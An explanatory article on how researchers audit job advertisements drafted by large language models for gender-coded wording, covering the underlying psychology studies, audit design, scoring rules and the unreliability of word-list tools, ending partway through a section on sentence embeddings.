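# Gender-coded language in job advertisements written by large language models: what the audits find

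## What are gender-coded words, and why are AI-written job ads checked for them?

Gender-coded words are words that people stereotypically associate with men or women, though the words themselves don't name a gender. "Competitive" and "independent" are associated with men, "supportive" and "understanding" with women. Employers use both kinds in job advertisements, probably without intending a gendered message. Some recruiters now get their first drafts from a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT that learned to produce text from a vast amount of human writing. Since 2022, researchers and recruitment-software companies have audited such drafts to find out whether the models exaggerate, copy or weaken the gendered wording of human advertisements. They prompt a model for job advertisements, count the coded words and, in the better-designed audits, compare the counts with those for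 advertisements written by people.

For an experiment in *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011) wrote two versions of an advertisement for the same real estate job. One tells the reader to "take our sales challenge", boasts of a competitive pay package, and asks for a self-confident person with decisive judgment who will analyze the market to set prices. The other invites the reader to "join our sales community", promises to support employees with an excellent package, and asks for a pleasant person with dependable judgment who will understand the market to set prices. Neither version mentions men or women. Nearly everything discussed below builds on this paper.

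Psychologists call words about independence, dominance and achievement "agentic", and words about care, cooperation and relationships "communal". Gender stereotypes associate the first set of traits with men and the second with women, so agentic words are labelled "masculine-coded" and communal words "feminine-coded".

### Coding is not marking

Coded wording differs from explicit marking, which names the gender the employer has in mind. "Salesman" and "he" in a list of duties both mark gender explicitly. American newspapers used to list jobs for men and jobs for women in separate columns, a practice that civil rights law had ended by 1973. Gaucher and colleagues describe two experiments by Bem and Bem (1973). Women were more interested in jobs such as lineman when the advertisement referred to both sexes than when it referred only to men. They also preferred male-dominated jobs when the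 same advertisements appeared in one alphabetical list instead of a column headed for men.

The problem persists in German because most job titles have a grammatical gender. An employer who needs a production worker can use the masculine form, *Produktionsmitarbeiter*, and add "(m/w/d)" to signal that anyone may apply, or can choose a title that includes the feminine form or is neutral. Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026), in *The Gender of Opportunity*, tested the effect of switching titles from the generic masculine to a gender-fair form on a major German job platform. Applications from women in business and management rose by roughly 50%, and applications from men did not fall. This is evidence about explicit gender marking, not about words like "competitive" or "supportive", which don't name a gender.

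Deleting the marked words leaves the coded ones in place, as Hu, Alshehabi Al-Ani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Balancing Gender Bias in Job Advertisements With Text-Level Bias Mitigation*. The coded words are also harder to remove, because an employer may want an ambitious or considerate person, and English does not always have a neutral word for the trait.

### The word list and the real advertisements

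Gaucher and colleagues compiled their word list from earlier psychology research, not from job advertisements. They drew on published sets of agentic and communal words, and on lists of traits that other researchers had classed as masculine or feminine. The list has 42 masculine entries and 40 feminine ones. Many are stems that match any ending, so "lead" also catches "leader" and "leadership", and "respon" catches both "responsive" and "responsibilities". Software then calculated the percentage of each advertisement's words that were on the masculine list and the percentage on the feminine list. Such broad matching affects how far these percentages can be trusted.

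Study 1 covered 493 advertisements from two Canadian job sites, for eleven occupations held mostly by men or mostly by women, from plumber (1% women) to administrative assistant (97% women). Masculine-coded words made up 0.97% of the text in advertisements for male-dominated occupations and 0.70% in those for female-dominated ones. The difference is 0.40 standard deviations, but it amounts to only about one extra masculine-coded word in every 370. The share of feminine-coded words did not differ reliably between the two groups (0.57% in male-dominated occupations and 0.67% in female-dominated ones).

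For Study 2, the researchers sorted 3,640 advertisements for student work placements at the University of Waterloo by the faculty each employer was targeting. They found the same pattern, though it was somewhat weaker. Masculine-coded words made up 1.12% of the text in advertisements aimed at male-dominated faculties such as engineering, and 0.91% in those aimed at female-dominated faculties such as arts, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. The share of feminine-coded words was nearly the same in both groups, at 0.67% and 0.65%.

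Both samples also contained more masculine-coded than feminine-coded words overall, 0.83% against 0.63% in Study 1 and 1.09% against 0.67% in Study 2. Since human advertisements already lean masculine on this list, a model whose advertisements contain more masculine than feminine words may be no more skewed than human writers. An audit can only determine this by comparing the model's advertisements with human ones.

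Gaucher and colleagues favored social dominance theory over social role theory because only the masculine words varied. Social role theory holds that people infer the traits a job needs from whoever usually does it, so it would predict extra feminine-coded words in advertisements for nurses. Social dominance theory holds that institutions tend to preserve the position of the dominant group, and it requires only that masculine wording be more common in advertisements for male-dominated fields. Study 1 alone would be weak support, since its feminine words leaned in the direction social role theory predicts and came close to significance when the analysis used the exact share of men in each occupation (p = .06). The much larger Study 2 is better support because its feminine words showed no such trend.

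### The experiments

The remaining three studies tested how the wording affects readers. The researchers wrote short advertisements of 70 to 115 words for six jobs (engineer, plumber, registered nurse, administrative assistant, real estate agent and retail sales manager), each in a masculine-coded and a feminine-coded version. The participants were introductory psychology students. In Studies 3 and 4, each participant read six advertisements, three in each style. In Study 5, each woman read only one advertisement, for the real estate agent job.

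| Study | Participants | What they rated | Masculine-coded ad | Feminine-coded ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 women, 15 men | Share of women in the job | 43% | 49% |
| 4 | 63 women | Appeal of the job (1 to 7) | 4.16 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 63 women | Sense of belonging (1 to 7) | 3.98 | 4.31 |
| 4 | 33 men | Appeal of the job (1 to 7) | 4.61 | 4.22 (not significant) |
| 5 | 118 women | Appeal of the job (1 to 7) | 3.86 | 4.34 |
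| 5 | 118 women | Sense of belonging (1 to 7) | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| 5 | 118 women | Own skill for the job (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.99 (not significant) |

So women rated jobs between a third and a half of a point less appealing, on a seven-point scale, when the advertisements used masculine-coded wording. They preferred the feminine-coded version regardless of the type of job, whether the advertisement was for a plumber or a nurse. In Study 4, men preferred the masculine-coded version, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the wording had no significant effect on their sense of belonging.

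The researchers argue that masculine-coded wording suggests to women that they would not fit in. In both studies, a statistical mediation analysis attributed part of the ads' lower appeal to a lower sense of belonging, measured by agreement with statements such as "I could fit in well at this company". Study 5 tested whether women instead read the masculine-coded version as asking for skills they lacked, but they rated their own ability about equally in both conditions. When the researchers asked participants in Studies 3 and 4 what had influenced their impressions, none mentioned the wording.

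An obvious weakness of these experiments is that their masculine-coded advertisements used far more coded language than real ones do. Masculine-coded words made up 8.4% of the text, with no feminine-coded words, while real advertisements average about 1%. Gaucher and colleagues responded that some real advertisements do reach 8%, though these are outliers, and that job seekers read dozens or hundreds of advertisements, so small effects might add up. The second answer is a conjecture that none of the five studies tested. The participants were also students rating jobs for course credit, not people deciding whether to apply, and the researchers called for a follow-up that measured behavior.

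### Does the wording change who applies?

Follow-up studies have produced much less clear-cut results than the experiments. The most discouraging is *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process* (Castilla and Rho, 2023), which combines an observational study of an online recruiting platform with a field experiment. The observational study covered 487,000 job seekers and 296,000 postings, according to ERE, a trade site for recruiters. Wording that was one standard deviation more feminine was associated with a 0.3% higher probability of a woman inquiring about the job compared with a man, according to MIT Sloan, Castilla's business school. In the experiment, Castilla and Rho randomly assigned 2,500 job seekers to a feminine, masculine or neutral description of the same job, and to a recruiter with a female name, a male name or no indicated gender. *Study Finds That Altering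 Gender-Based Language in Job Postings Does Little to Attract More Women* (Women in Academia Report, 2023) reports that neither the wording nor the recruiter's gender was significantly associated with a woman's probability of applying. With about 830 people per wording, only some of them women, the experiment was too small to rule out a small effect. The observational study was large enough to detect one but found almost none.

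A study from Innsbruck offers more support for part of the idea. Brandl, Eggenhofer-Rehart and colleagues (2024), in *Einfluss von Sprache in Stellenanzeigen auf Bewerbungsverhalten* ("the influence of language in job advertisements on application behavior"), analyzed 391 advertisements from the staffing company Randstad Austria and the 17,686 applications they received. Their own word list drew on ratings from 967 people of working age, who judged how attractive they found common words in Austrian job advertisements. A word counted as feminine-coded if women liked it better than men did, and it scored one to three points depending on the size of the gap. This list therefore codes words by what each group prefers, while the 2011 list codes them by stereotype.

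After controlling for pay, location, the share of women in the occupation and other factors, Brandl and colleagues found that each extra point of feminine-coded wording was associated with 3.8% higher odds that an applicant was a woman. With the same controls, masculine-coded wording had no significant link with the share of women among applicants. An exploratory analysis suggested that masculine-coded wording was associated with fewer women applicants only in female-dominated fields, and with slightly more in male-dominated ones, the reverse of the usual concern.

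The paper advises employers that four more points of feminine-coded wording could lift the share of women among applicants from 25% to 35%, but its own odds ratio implies a rise to about 28%. The larger figure seems to come from reading a relative increase of nearly 3% per point as nearly three percentage points. Feminine-coded wording carried 6% of the model's explanatory weight, compared with 34% for the share of women already in the occupation and 23% for a female contact person. The study is observational, so employers who choose such words may differ in other ways that women notice. The team was also testing the word list behind its own free advertisement-checking tool.

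*Debiasing job ads by replacing masculine language increases gender diversity of applicant pools* (He and Kang, 2025) makes the strongest recent claim in favor of changing the wording. UCLA Anderson Review, published by the business school at Joyce He's university, reports that women made up 41% of applicants where masculine-coded wording was below average and 34% where it was above. The wording may not explain this difference, because male-dominated occupations draw fewer women anyway and, as the 2011 studies showed, their ads contain more masculine-coded words. He and Kang therefore also edited a real ad, which a Canadian investment firm ran every month for an entry-level job, and studied data on more than 3,000 applicants. They concluded that replacing masculine language makes the applicant pool more gender-diverse. Editing the ad gives better evidence than the correlation does, but this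 test covered only one job at one firm.

They replaced masculine words with neutral ones rather than feminine ones because, as they explain in an article for the Rotman School of Management, "feminizing" an advertisement could provoke a backlash against women who don't present themselves as feminine. Gaucher and colleagues had raised the same concern, that an advertisement full of warm language might attract more women and then lead the employer to rate the assertive ones lower. In *Removing masculine defaults in the hiring process*, a commentary on the study, Cheryan and Muragishi (2025) call for research on whether the effects differ between subgroups of women and of men.

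These results are hard to reconcile. He and Kang report a gain from removing masculine-coded words, Brandl and colleagues find a link only for feminine-coded words, and Castilla and Rho find almost no effect from either. Taken together, the results suggest that coded wording may shift who applies, probably only slightly, and that the 2011 laboratory ratings overstate the effect of an ordinary advertisement. A coding score measures wording, and nobody can yet use it to estimate how many women an advertisement deterred from applying.

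### How coded words could get into a model's drafts

A language model learns to predict which words come next in human text. If advertisements for engineers in that text contain "lead" and "competitive" more often than advertisements for nurses do, those words become more probable when someone asks the model for an engineering advertisement. Researchers had already seen a similar effect in word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a list of numbers learned from text. Hu and colleagues describe how the numbers for "she" and "he" differ in much the same way as those for "mother" and "father", and how the numbers also reflect gender stereotypes in the training text. Developers then train language models further to make their answers more useful and less offensive, which could weaken or even reverse the pattern. Theory alone therefore can't establish whether a model's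 advertisements will use more masculine or more feminine wording.

A recruiter who uses a model for a first draft typically enters a job title and a few requirements, then edits the result. The recruiter will notice "salesman" but is less likely to notice "competitive", given that the participants who read advertisements full of such words never mentioned them. Since many employers use the same few models, any gender skew in a model's word choice would recur in advertisements from unrelated companies.

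## How does an audit get from a prompt to a score?

To score a model's job advertisements, an auditor chooses occupations, writes prompts, collects several drafts for each prompt, finds human advertisements to compare them with, cleans the text, counts the coded words and compares the results. The choices made at each step can change the outcome, so two audits of the same model can disagree even if neither contains a mistake.

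### Occupations and prompts

Since human-written advertisements for male-dominated occupations contain more masculine-coded words, an audit that covers mainly engineers and plumbers will get a relatively masculine average even from a model that copies human writers exactly. Choosing the occupations by a rule is safer than choosing them by hand, because a rule stops the auditor from picking the jobs with the most familiar stereotypes. *Examination of residency program websites for the use of gendered language and imagery* (Read, Tracz and colleagues, 2023), which studied American programs that train doctors in a specialty, ranked the specialties by their share of women, took the two at each end, and added two near an even split. However, a sample of extremes gives little information about the jobs in between. The first audit, of GPT-3, covered 15 jobs, which isn't many for finding a pattern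 across occupations.

The simplest request is a neutral prompt, which names only the job, such as "Write a job ad for a carpenter". The model then has to invent the duties, the employer and the pay, so any coded words come from the model and not the prompt. Real recruiters usually supply more detail, and some auditors try to imitate them. *Uncovering Gender Bias in AI-Generated Job Ads*, Yanni's poster from the University of Vienna, gave GPT-4 the role of a recruiter.

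Models tend to repeat the wording of a detailed prompt. If the auditor asks for "leadership experience", the draft will probably mention leadership, and the audit will count the auditor's own word as the model's. A diversity prompt also asks for unbiased wording or mentions diversity in hiring. Because it tests whether the model can avoid coded words on request, auditors should report its results separately from those of neutral prompts.

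### Repeated samples and temperature

A language model usually responds to the same prompt with a different advertisement each time. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each point it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly this draw favors the likeliest tokens. At a temperature of 1 the software uses the probabilities as they are. At any other temperature *T* it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

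new probability of token *i* = *pᵢ*^(1/*T*) ÷ (sum of *pⱼ*^(1/*T*) over all tokens *j*)

Suppose a sentence begins "We offer a" and has only two possible continuations, "competitive" with a probability of 75% and "supportive" with 25%. At temperature 1, three drafts in four will contain "competitive", the masculine-coded word. At 0.7, the setting Yanni used, 83% of drafts will contain it, and as the temperature approaches 0, all of them will. An auditor who sets the temperature to 0 to make the results repeatable may therefore turn a mild tendency into a uniform result. Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, but temperature affects their choices in the same way.

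Since the drafts vary, a single draft per occupation is weak evidence. If the scores of individual drafts for one job have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average score of *n* drafts has a standard error of 3/√*n*. That is 3 points for one draft, about 0.95 for ten and 0.3 for a hundred. But extra drafts from one prompt don't show what a differently worded prompt would have produced.

Yanni also limited each draft to 480 tokens, very roughly 360 English words. This limit can cut off the end of a long advertisement, where employers often put the benefits and an equal opportunities statement.

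### The human baseline

The human baseline is the set of human-written advertisements that the auditor compares with the model's. Ideally it covers the same occupations and country as the prompts. Yanni used 839 advertisements from Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models. A ready-made dataset saves a lot of work, but it may not have the same mix of jobs as the prompts. If it doesn't, the comparison partly measures differences between occupations.

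An audit's result also depends on when the human advertisements were posted. In a Delft master's thesis, *Gender Bias in Computer Science Job Advertisements*, Dutta (2025) scored nearly 470,000 computing jobs posted on LinkedIn between 2014 and 2024. Masculine-coded advertisements made up 58.9% of the postings from 2018 and 46.3% of those from 2024. If 52% of a model's advertisements were masculine-coded, the model would look less masculine than the human writers of 2018 but more masculine than those of 2024. A "human" baseline from 2024 may also include advertisements that a model drafted, because recruiters have had ChatGPT since late 2022.

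### Cleaning the text

Raw advertisements contain web code, employer names, headings and boilerplate, and the auditor has to decide what to remove. Dikshit, Bouamor and Habash (2024), in *Investigating Gender Bias in STEM Job Advertisements*, collected 6,031 advertisements for academic jobs in science and engineering. They deleted web code and numbers and replaced university names and job titles with placeholders. Replacing titles can noticeably change a count, because the stem "analy" on the masculine list matches "analyst" every time the title appears. Dutta removed duplicates so that a text an employer posted under several company accounts would count only once.

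Yanni removed the heading "Responsibilities:" because it matches an entry on the feminine list and would have distorted the results. This makes sense if Yanni also removed it from the human advertisements, but the poster mentions removing it only from GPT-4's. If the human advertisements kept the heading, removing it made GPT-4's look more masculine by comparison.

Equal opportunity statements need a similar decision. The phrase "committed to an inclusive workplace" contains two words, "committed" and "inclusive", that many checking tools list as feminine. If the model adds such a statement and the human writers don't, its advertisements will score as more feminine even if both describe the job in the same way.

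### Counting the words

Most audits and checking tools start from the 2011 word list. Kat Matfield turned it into a free website called Gender Decoder (2016), which highlights the coded words in an advertisement and gives an overall verdict. She told CNN that research on bias was hard to apply in everyday life (*"Lead." "Champion." "Interpret." "Collaborate."*, 2018).

Gender Decoder counts the masculine-coded and feminine-coded words in an advertisement and bases its verdict on which kind is more common. University of Oregon's *What is Gender Decoder for Job Ads?* (2019) describes the analysis as mainly a tally of the two kinds, and *Gender Decoder for tech job ads*, a remake of the tool, describes the verdict as based on their relative proportion. Neither gives the cut-offs between verdicts. In one published example, a journalist writing DataIQ's *Finding the right words* pasted in a 100-word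 advertisement for a data scientist. The tool counted three masculine-coded words ("driven", "analysis" and "analysing") and one feminine-coded word ("understanding"), and its verdict was "masculine-coded".

The same advertisement would get a milder rating from another tool. Compono's *Gender decoder*, which a recruitment-software company built on the 2011 list, treats equal counts as balanced, a gap of one or two words as a "subtle lean", three to five as "coded", and six or more as "strongly coded". The company's explanation cites no experiment on job seekers to support these thresholds, so they appear to be a designer's choice.

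The word list itself varies from one tool to the next. The remake of Gender Decoder has 52 masculine and 49 feminine entries, about ten more of each than the original list, partly because it includes spelling variants such as "headstrong" and "head-strong". It also includes the stem "shar", where the Oregon copy has "share" and "sharin". As a result, the "sharp" in "a sharp eye for detail" is feminine-coded in the remake but neutral in the Oregon copy.

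Dutta combined the 2011 list with several others, then dropped eight common words, including "lead", "analysis", "support" and "understanding", after two researchers checked how computing advertisements used them. Lists in other languages can differ even more. In an example German advertisement from *Towards gender-inclusive job postings*, three checking tools agreed on only two words, those for "support" and "independence".

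The auditor must also decide whether to count repeated words. Read and colleagues counted every occurrence, so a page that used "lead" five times got five masculine words. Counting each distinct word once would have given it one. They also compared their program with a manual count on three websites and found complete agreement. This confirms that the program could find the words on the list, but not that each one had a gendered meaning in its sentence.

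### Three scoring rules

Let *M* be the number of masculine-coded words in an advertisement, *F* the number of feminine-coded words and *W* the number of all words. The simplest coding score is the difference between the two counts:

*C* = *M* − *F*

A positive score means the advertisement has more masculine-coded words than feminine-coded ones, and a negative score means the reverse. The weakness of this rule is that scores grow with length. In the first of the 2011 studies, the advertisements averaged 0.2 more masculine-coded than feminine-coded words per 100 words. At that rate, a 300-word advertisement would score +0.6 and a 600-word advertisement in the same style would score +1.2. If a model writes longer advertisements than people do, its advertisements can score as more masculine for that reason alone.

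Densities, the percentages that Gaucher and colleagues calculated, avoid this problem:

masculine density = 100 × *M* / *W*

feminine density = 100 × *F* / *W*

An auditor who wants a single number can subtract the second density from the first. Densities allow a fair comparison between short and long texts, but they fall whenever someone adds neutral text, such as three paragraphs about the company's history, even though a job seeker still reads the same number of coded words.

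The remaining rule first gives each advertisement a label and then reports how common each label is:

masculine share = 100 × (number of advertisements labelled masculine) / (number of all advertisements)

The feminine and neutral shares are calculated the same way, and the three add up to 100%. For the word-counting part of their study, Dikshit and colleagues labelled an advertisement "agentic" if it had more masculine-coded than feminine-coded words, "communal" if it had fewer and "balanced" if the numbers were equal.

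Shares are easy to understand, but they don't show how large the difference is. An advertisement with one extra masculine-coded word counts the same as one with ten. A small change in wording can also move many advertisements from one category to another. In Dutta's data, the share of advertisements coded masculine fell by more than 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024, yet the year of posting explained less than 1% of the variation in the underlying scores.

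The score also depends on how broadly an audit defines "neutral". Dutta's rule counts an advertisement as neutral only if its masculine and feminine sides balance exactly, and about 9% of the 2024 postings did. Yanni classed 69.4% of the human advertisements as neutral but doesn't state the rule. A broader neutral category could explain part of the gap, but so could the studies' different advertisements and word lists.

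The choice of score sometimes determines the finding. Read and colleagues found no significant difference between the websites of male-dominated and female-dominated specialties in the number of masculine-coded words. When they divided the masculine count by the feminine count, male-dominated specialties scored significantly higher (p < .0001), because the pages for female-dominated specialties had more feminine-coded words, with an average of 16 in pediatrics and 7 in orthopedic surgery. The ratio is also undefined for pages with no feminine-coded words, and their sample included such pages.

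### A worked example

Consider this invented advertisement:

> We are looking for an experienced carpenter to join our workshop. Responsibilities: You will lead small building projects, analyze drawings and order materials. You will support two apprentices and show an understanding of what each customer wants. We offer competitive pay, paid vacation and a company van. You need a driver's license and five years of practice. Send us your résumé.

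Without the heading "Responsibilities", it has 60 words. Three of them match the masculine list in the remake of Gender Decoder ("lead", "analyze" and "competitive") and two match the feminine list ("support" and "understanding"). The scores are:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 3 − 2 | +1 |
| Masculine density | 100 × 3 / 60 | 5.0% |
| Feminine density | 100 × 2 / 60 | 3.3% |
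| Difference in density | 5.0 − 3.3 | +1.7 percentage points |

Under the rule of Dikshit and colleagues, this advertisement is agentic, which corresponds to masculine, and under Compono's cut-offs it has a subtle masculine lean. Both densities are several times higher than in real advertisements because an example this short needs a few coded words to be useful. At the average rates from 2011, a 60-word text would contain about half a masculine-coded word.

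Leaving the heading in adds one feminine-coded word, so the count becomes 3 − 3 = 0, both densities become 100 × 3 / 61 = 4.9%, and the label changes to balanced. Discarding "competitive" because it describes the pay and not the carpenter also produces a tie, at two words each. If the employer adds 60 words of neutral text about the company to the cleaned advertisement, the count stays at +1 but the densities halve to 2.5% and 1.7%.

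Dutta used a more elaborate score, adapted from earlier German research. It gives each coded word a weight of 1, or 2 if more than one source lists it. The formula subtracts the masculine total from the feminine total, divides the difference by their sum to get *x*, and converts *x* into a score using 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)). If each coded word has a weight of 1, the cleaned carpenter advertisement has *x* = (2 − 3) / 5 = −0.2 and a score of 0.45.

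The thesis treats scores above 0.5 as masculine, so the formula as printed would label this advertisement feminine. The thesis probably has the two totals in the wrong order, since reversing them gives 0.55. Anyone reusing a published score should first try it on an example like this. The formula also doesn't account for how many coded words there are, so among advertisements with no feminine-coded words, one with a single masculine-coded word gets the same score as one with twenty.

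### Overall tilt and slope across occupations

Once every advertisement has a score, the auditor can average the scores for each occupation and compare the model with the human baseline. A model can differ from human writers in two ways that are easy to confuse. It may shift all its advertisements towards masculine or feminine wording, whatever the job. The overall tilt, which is the model's average score minus the human average, measures this shift. The model may also widen or narrow the differences between jobs. This is measured by the slope across occupations, which is how much the model's score changes for each one-point rise in the human score from one occupation to another.

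The following scores are invented, with positive numbers for masculine wording:

| | Human ads | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | −2 | +1 | −4 | −1 |
| Administrator | 0 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Electrician | +2 | +5 | +4 | +1 |
| Overall tilt | | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope | | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The human scores rise by 4 points from nurse to electrician. Model A's also rise by 4, from +1 to +5, so its slope is 4 / 4 = 1. It mirrors the differences between occupations, although it makes every advertisement more masculine and even turns the nurse advertisement from feminine to masculine. Model B's scores rise by 8 points, which gives a slope of 8 / 4 = 2, so it amplifies the differences. Model C's rise by only 2, for a slope of 0.5, so it softens them. With more occupations, the auditor would fit a straight line:

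model score = *a* + *b* × human score

Here *b* is the slope. The constant *a* equals the overall tilt in this example because the human scores average zero, but the two can differ in other cases. A model can also combine both effects. For example, scores of −1, +3 and +7 would have a tilt of +3 and a slope of 2.

Model B doubles the gap between nurses and electricians, but an audit that reports only the average over all jobs would show nothing unusual about it. Reporting the share of advertisements with each label would not reveal the change either. If each score in the table stood for one advertisement, the human writers, model B and model C would all have one feminine, one neutral and one masculine label, while model A would have three masculine labels. Readers can therefore tell whether a model amplifies, mirrors or softens stereotypes only if the audit publishes scores by occupation.

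Tilt and slope are best understood as an aid to reading the studies, since auditors don't necessarily calculate either of them. The slope also has a known bias. The human score for an occupation is itself an estimate from a limited number of advertisements, and random errors in it spread the human scores out without moving the model's scores to match. This pulls the estimated slope towards zero. The expected slope is approximately:

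estimated slope = true slope × (variance of the true human scores) / (variance of the true human scores + variance of the errors)

The human scores in the table have a variance of about 2.67. If individual advertisements have a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the sampling example above, and the auditor has ten human advertisements per occupation, the error variance is 9 / 10 = 0.9. A model that mirrors human writing perfectly will then appear to have a slope of about 0.75, or 0.97 with a hundred advertisements per occupation. Random errors in the model's own scores make the slope less certain but don't bias it.

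A slope somewhat below 1 is therefore weak evidence that a model softens stereotypes, particularly when the human sample is small. A slope well above 1 is stronger evidence that it exaggerates them, because this bias lowers the slope. Auditors can check how noisy the human baseline is by randomly splitting each occupation's human advertisements in half and scoring the halves separately. If the scores differ widely, the baseline is too noisy to take the slope at face value.

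## How far can the scores be trusted?

Counts of coded words can be wrong because a word list also matches many words that have nothing to do with gender. The feminine stem "respon" matches the heading "Responsibilities", so Yanni deleted that heading from GPT-4's drafts. "Kind" is on the feminine list as a personality trait, but it also matches "what kind of experience do you have?"

### False matches

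The University of Oregon published a copy of the Gender Decoder list, which makes it easy to look for other cases. The phrases below could all appear in an ordinary advertisement, and none describes a masculine or feminine trait.

| Phrase | Matching entry | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| "pay depends on experience" | depend | feminine |
| "the search committee" | commit | feminine |
| "an NHS Trust" (a British hospital employer) | trust | feminine |
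| "prepare construction tenders" | tender | feminine |
| "confidential records" | confident | masculine |
| "follow up sales leads" | lead | masculine |
| "intellectual property" | intellect | masculine |
| "individuals with disabilities" | individual | masculine |

False matches alone can determine an advertisement's label. An invented advertisement for a warehouse planner might read: "Responsibilities: arranging deliveries. Pay depends on experience. Feel free to call us with any kind of question." It has no masculine-coded words and four feminine-coded ones ("responsibilities", "depends", "feel" and "kind"), all of which are false matches.

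Scores for real advertisements are harder to interpret. Chernykh's (2024) Darmstadt master's thesis, *Analyse der genderspezifischen Sprache in Stellenanzeigen am Beispiel des Tools „Scan Neutral“*, is about a rival to Gender Decoder from the IT company CGI. Chernykh pasted a randomly chosen English advertisement for an IT job into Gender Decoder, which found ten feminine-coded and seven masculine-coded words and rated the text "strongly feminine-coded". Three of the seven masculine matches were "competency" or "competence", which refer to the ability to do a job, not to competitiveness. "Support" accounted for three of the ten feminine matches and "together" for two. If Gender Decoder had counted each distinct word once, the result would have been seven feminine-coded words to six masculine-coded ones.

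In the carpenter advertisement above, the heading "Responsibilities" alone changed the label from masculine to balanced. Many real advertisements are also one word away from a different label. When Dikshit and colleagues applied the 2011 list to their 6,031 academic job advertisements, 16.1% had equal numbers of masculine-coded and feminine-coded words. Adding one heading that matches the feminine list would change all of these from balanced to feminine. It would also change every advertisement with a masculine lead of one word to balanced.

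False matches distort a comparison less if they are equally common in the model's advertisements and the human ones. Different layouts can make them more common in one set. Suppose 90% of a model's drafts contain the heading "Responsibilities" but only 40% of the human advertisements do. The heading then adds, on average, half a feminine-coded word more to the model's advertisements than to the human ones. At the 2011 rates, that would nearly cancel the masculine lean of a 300-word advertisement (about 0.6 words).

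Better stems prevent some false matches, but not all. Compono's list has no "respon", so the heading doesn't count, and it has "analytical" instead of "analy", so "analyst" doesn't count either. (The company says its stems appear exactly as in the research, but both of these differ from it.) Its stem "confiden" still matches "confidential".

### Four tools, one set of advertisements

If the research behind the lists settled what counts as gender-coded, tools based on it should mostly agree. Helena Mihaljević and three colleagues in Berlin tested this for *Towards gender-inclusive job postings*, using all four checking tools they could find on the German market. All four are based on research about agentic and communal traits. FührMINT, modelled on Gender Decoder, is a free tool from the Technical University of Munich, while BetterAds, 100W and Stafff came from companies.

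The researchers collected 160,246 advertisements in late 2020 from the federal employment agency, Google Jobs and an apprenticeship site. Stafff went off the market partway through, so it scored only the 86,132 advertisements that did not come from Google Jobs. On that smaller set, the tools gave these labels:

| Tool | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| FührMINT | 17% | 74% | 9% |
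| BetterAds | 82% | 12% | 6% |
| 100W | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Stafff | 44% | 34% | 22% |

All four tools gave the same label to only 11.6% of the advertisements. Given how often each tool uses each label, chance alone would produce agreement on about 5%. BetterAds and 100W agreed on over 70%, but chance alone would produce 69% agreement between two tools that each label about 82% of advertisements masculine. FührMINT and Stafff agreed on just under 43%, against about 34% by chance, so they may have had more in common than BetterAds and 100W.

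A tool could have an odd cut-off and still rank advertisements sensibly. To check this, Mihaljević and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of advertisements, recorded which advertisement in each pair each tool scored as more feminine, and repeated the process ten times. 100W and FührMINT agreed on 63% of pairs. Stafff and BetterAds agreed on 50%, roughly the rate expected by chance.

### Why the tools disagree

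The tools don't measure quite the same thing. BetterAds sorts words into "push" and "pull" according to whether they put applicants off, especially women. It also uses research suggesting that women respond better to requirements described as behaviour than as fixed traits. It therefore marks *Teamfähigkeit* ("ability to work in a team") as a push word and suggests "likes to work in a team" instead. FührMINT and 100W count the same word as feminine. Similarly, Stafff counts *Flexibilität* ("flexibility") as feminine, while BetterAds marks it as a push word.

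The software also looks for words in different ways. FührMINT searches for stems anywhere inside a word, which is risky in German because the language forms long compounds. Its masculine stem "leit", from *leiten* ("to lead"), turns up in *Gleitzeit* ("flextime"). In Chernykh's test of the tool, it also matched *begleitest* ("you accompany"), which sounds communal, if anything. The stem "führ", from another verb meaning "to lead", matches *Führerschein* ("driver's license"), which is one of the five masculine words FührMINT finds most often. The tool classed 556 different words as both masculine and feminine.

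100W analyzes grammar and context to work out a word's meaning, and none of its words ended up in both categories. The same approach would work for "kind" in English, because part-of-speech software can tell the noun from the adjective. Even then, the labels depend on the choice of cut-off. 100W labels an advertisement neutral only if its score is between 0.85 and 0.9, and it labels a text with no coded words as masculine. When the researchers rescored every tool by whether masculine or feminine words were more common, half of the advertisements that 100W had labeled masculine and all those it had labeled neutral became feminine. Much of the gap between 100W and FührMINT therefore comes from their cut-offs.

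Nobody can say which tool is right. Mihaljević and colleagues point out that no collection of advertisements includes real-world measurements of how strongly each one deters women. Without such data, an auditor can check whether software finds the words on its list but not whether it labels the advertisement correctly.

The tools agree more when the researchers group the advertisements. In the Google Jobs data, health, care and social services had the highest share of feminine labels in FührMINT and 100W, and one of the highest in BetterAds. These three tools, but not Stafff, also labelled advertisements for managers masculine more often than those for jobs without leadership duties. FührMINT's result is partly due to having "lead" on its masculine list, but BetterAds also showed a gap (82% against 71%), and it lists neither German verb for leading. Grouped results still call for caution,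 because computing was among the most masculine fields in BetterAds but slightly more feminine than average in FührMINT.

The label on a single draft is therefore very weak evidence about a language model. A finding that most of the model's advertisements are masculine is not much better, because another tool might label most of them feminine. It is safer to compare the model's advertisements with human ones scored by the same tool, or to compare occupations, although both comparisons still depend on the tool's word list.

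### Scoring whole passages

Word lists also ignore the rest of the sentence. Dikshit and colleagues give the example of "competitive", which describes the candidate in "a competitive member to join our team" and the pay in "competitive remuneration". Gender Decoder would count both as masculine.

The researchers tried to solve this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that can represent whole sentences. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers split each advertisement into sentences, dropped those containing technical terms such as "physics" or "Python", and used a ready-made model to turn each remaining sentence into an embedding. An algorithm called k-means then sorted the sentences into three groups, placing each sentence in the group whose average it was closest to. They also averaged the sentence embeddings within each advertisement and sorted whole advertisements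 the same way.

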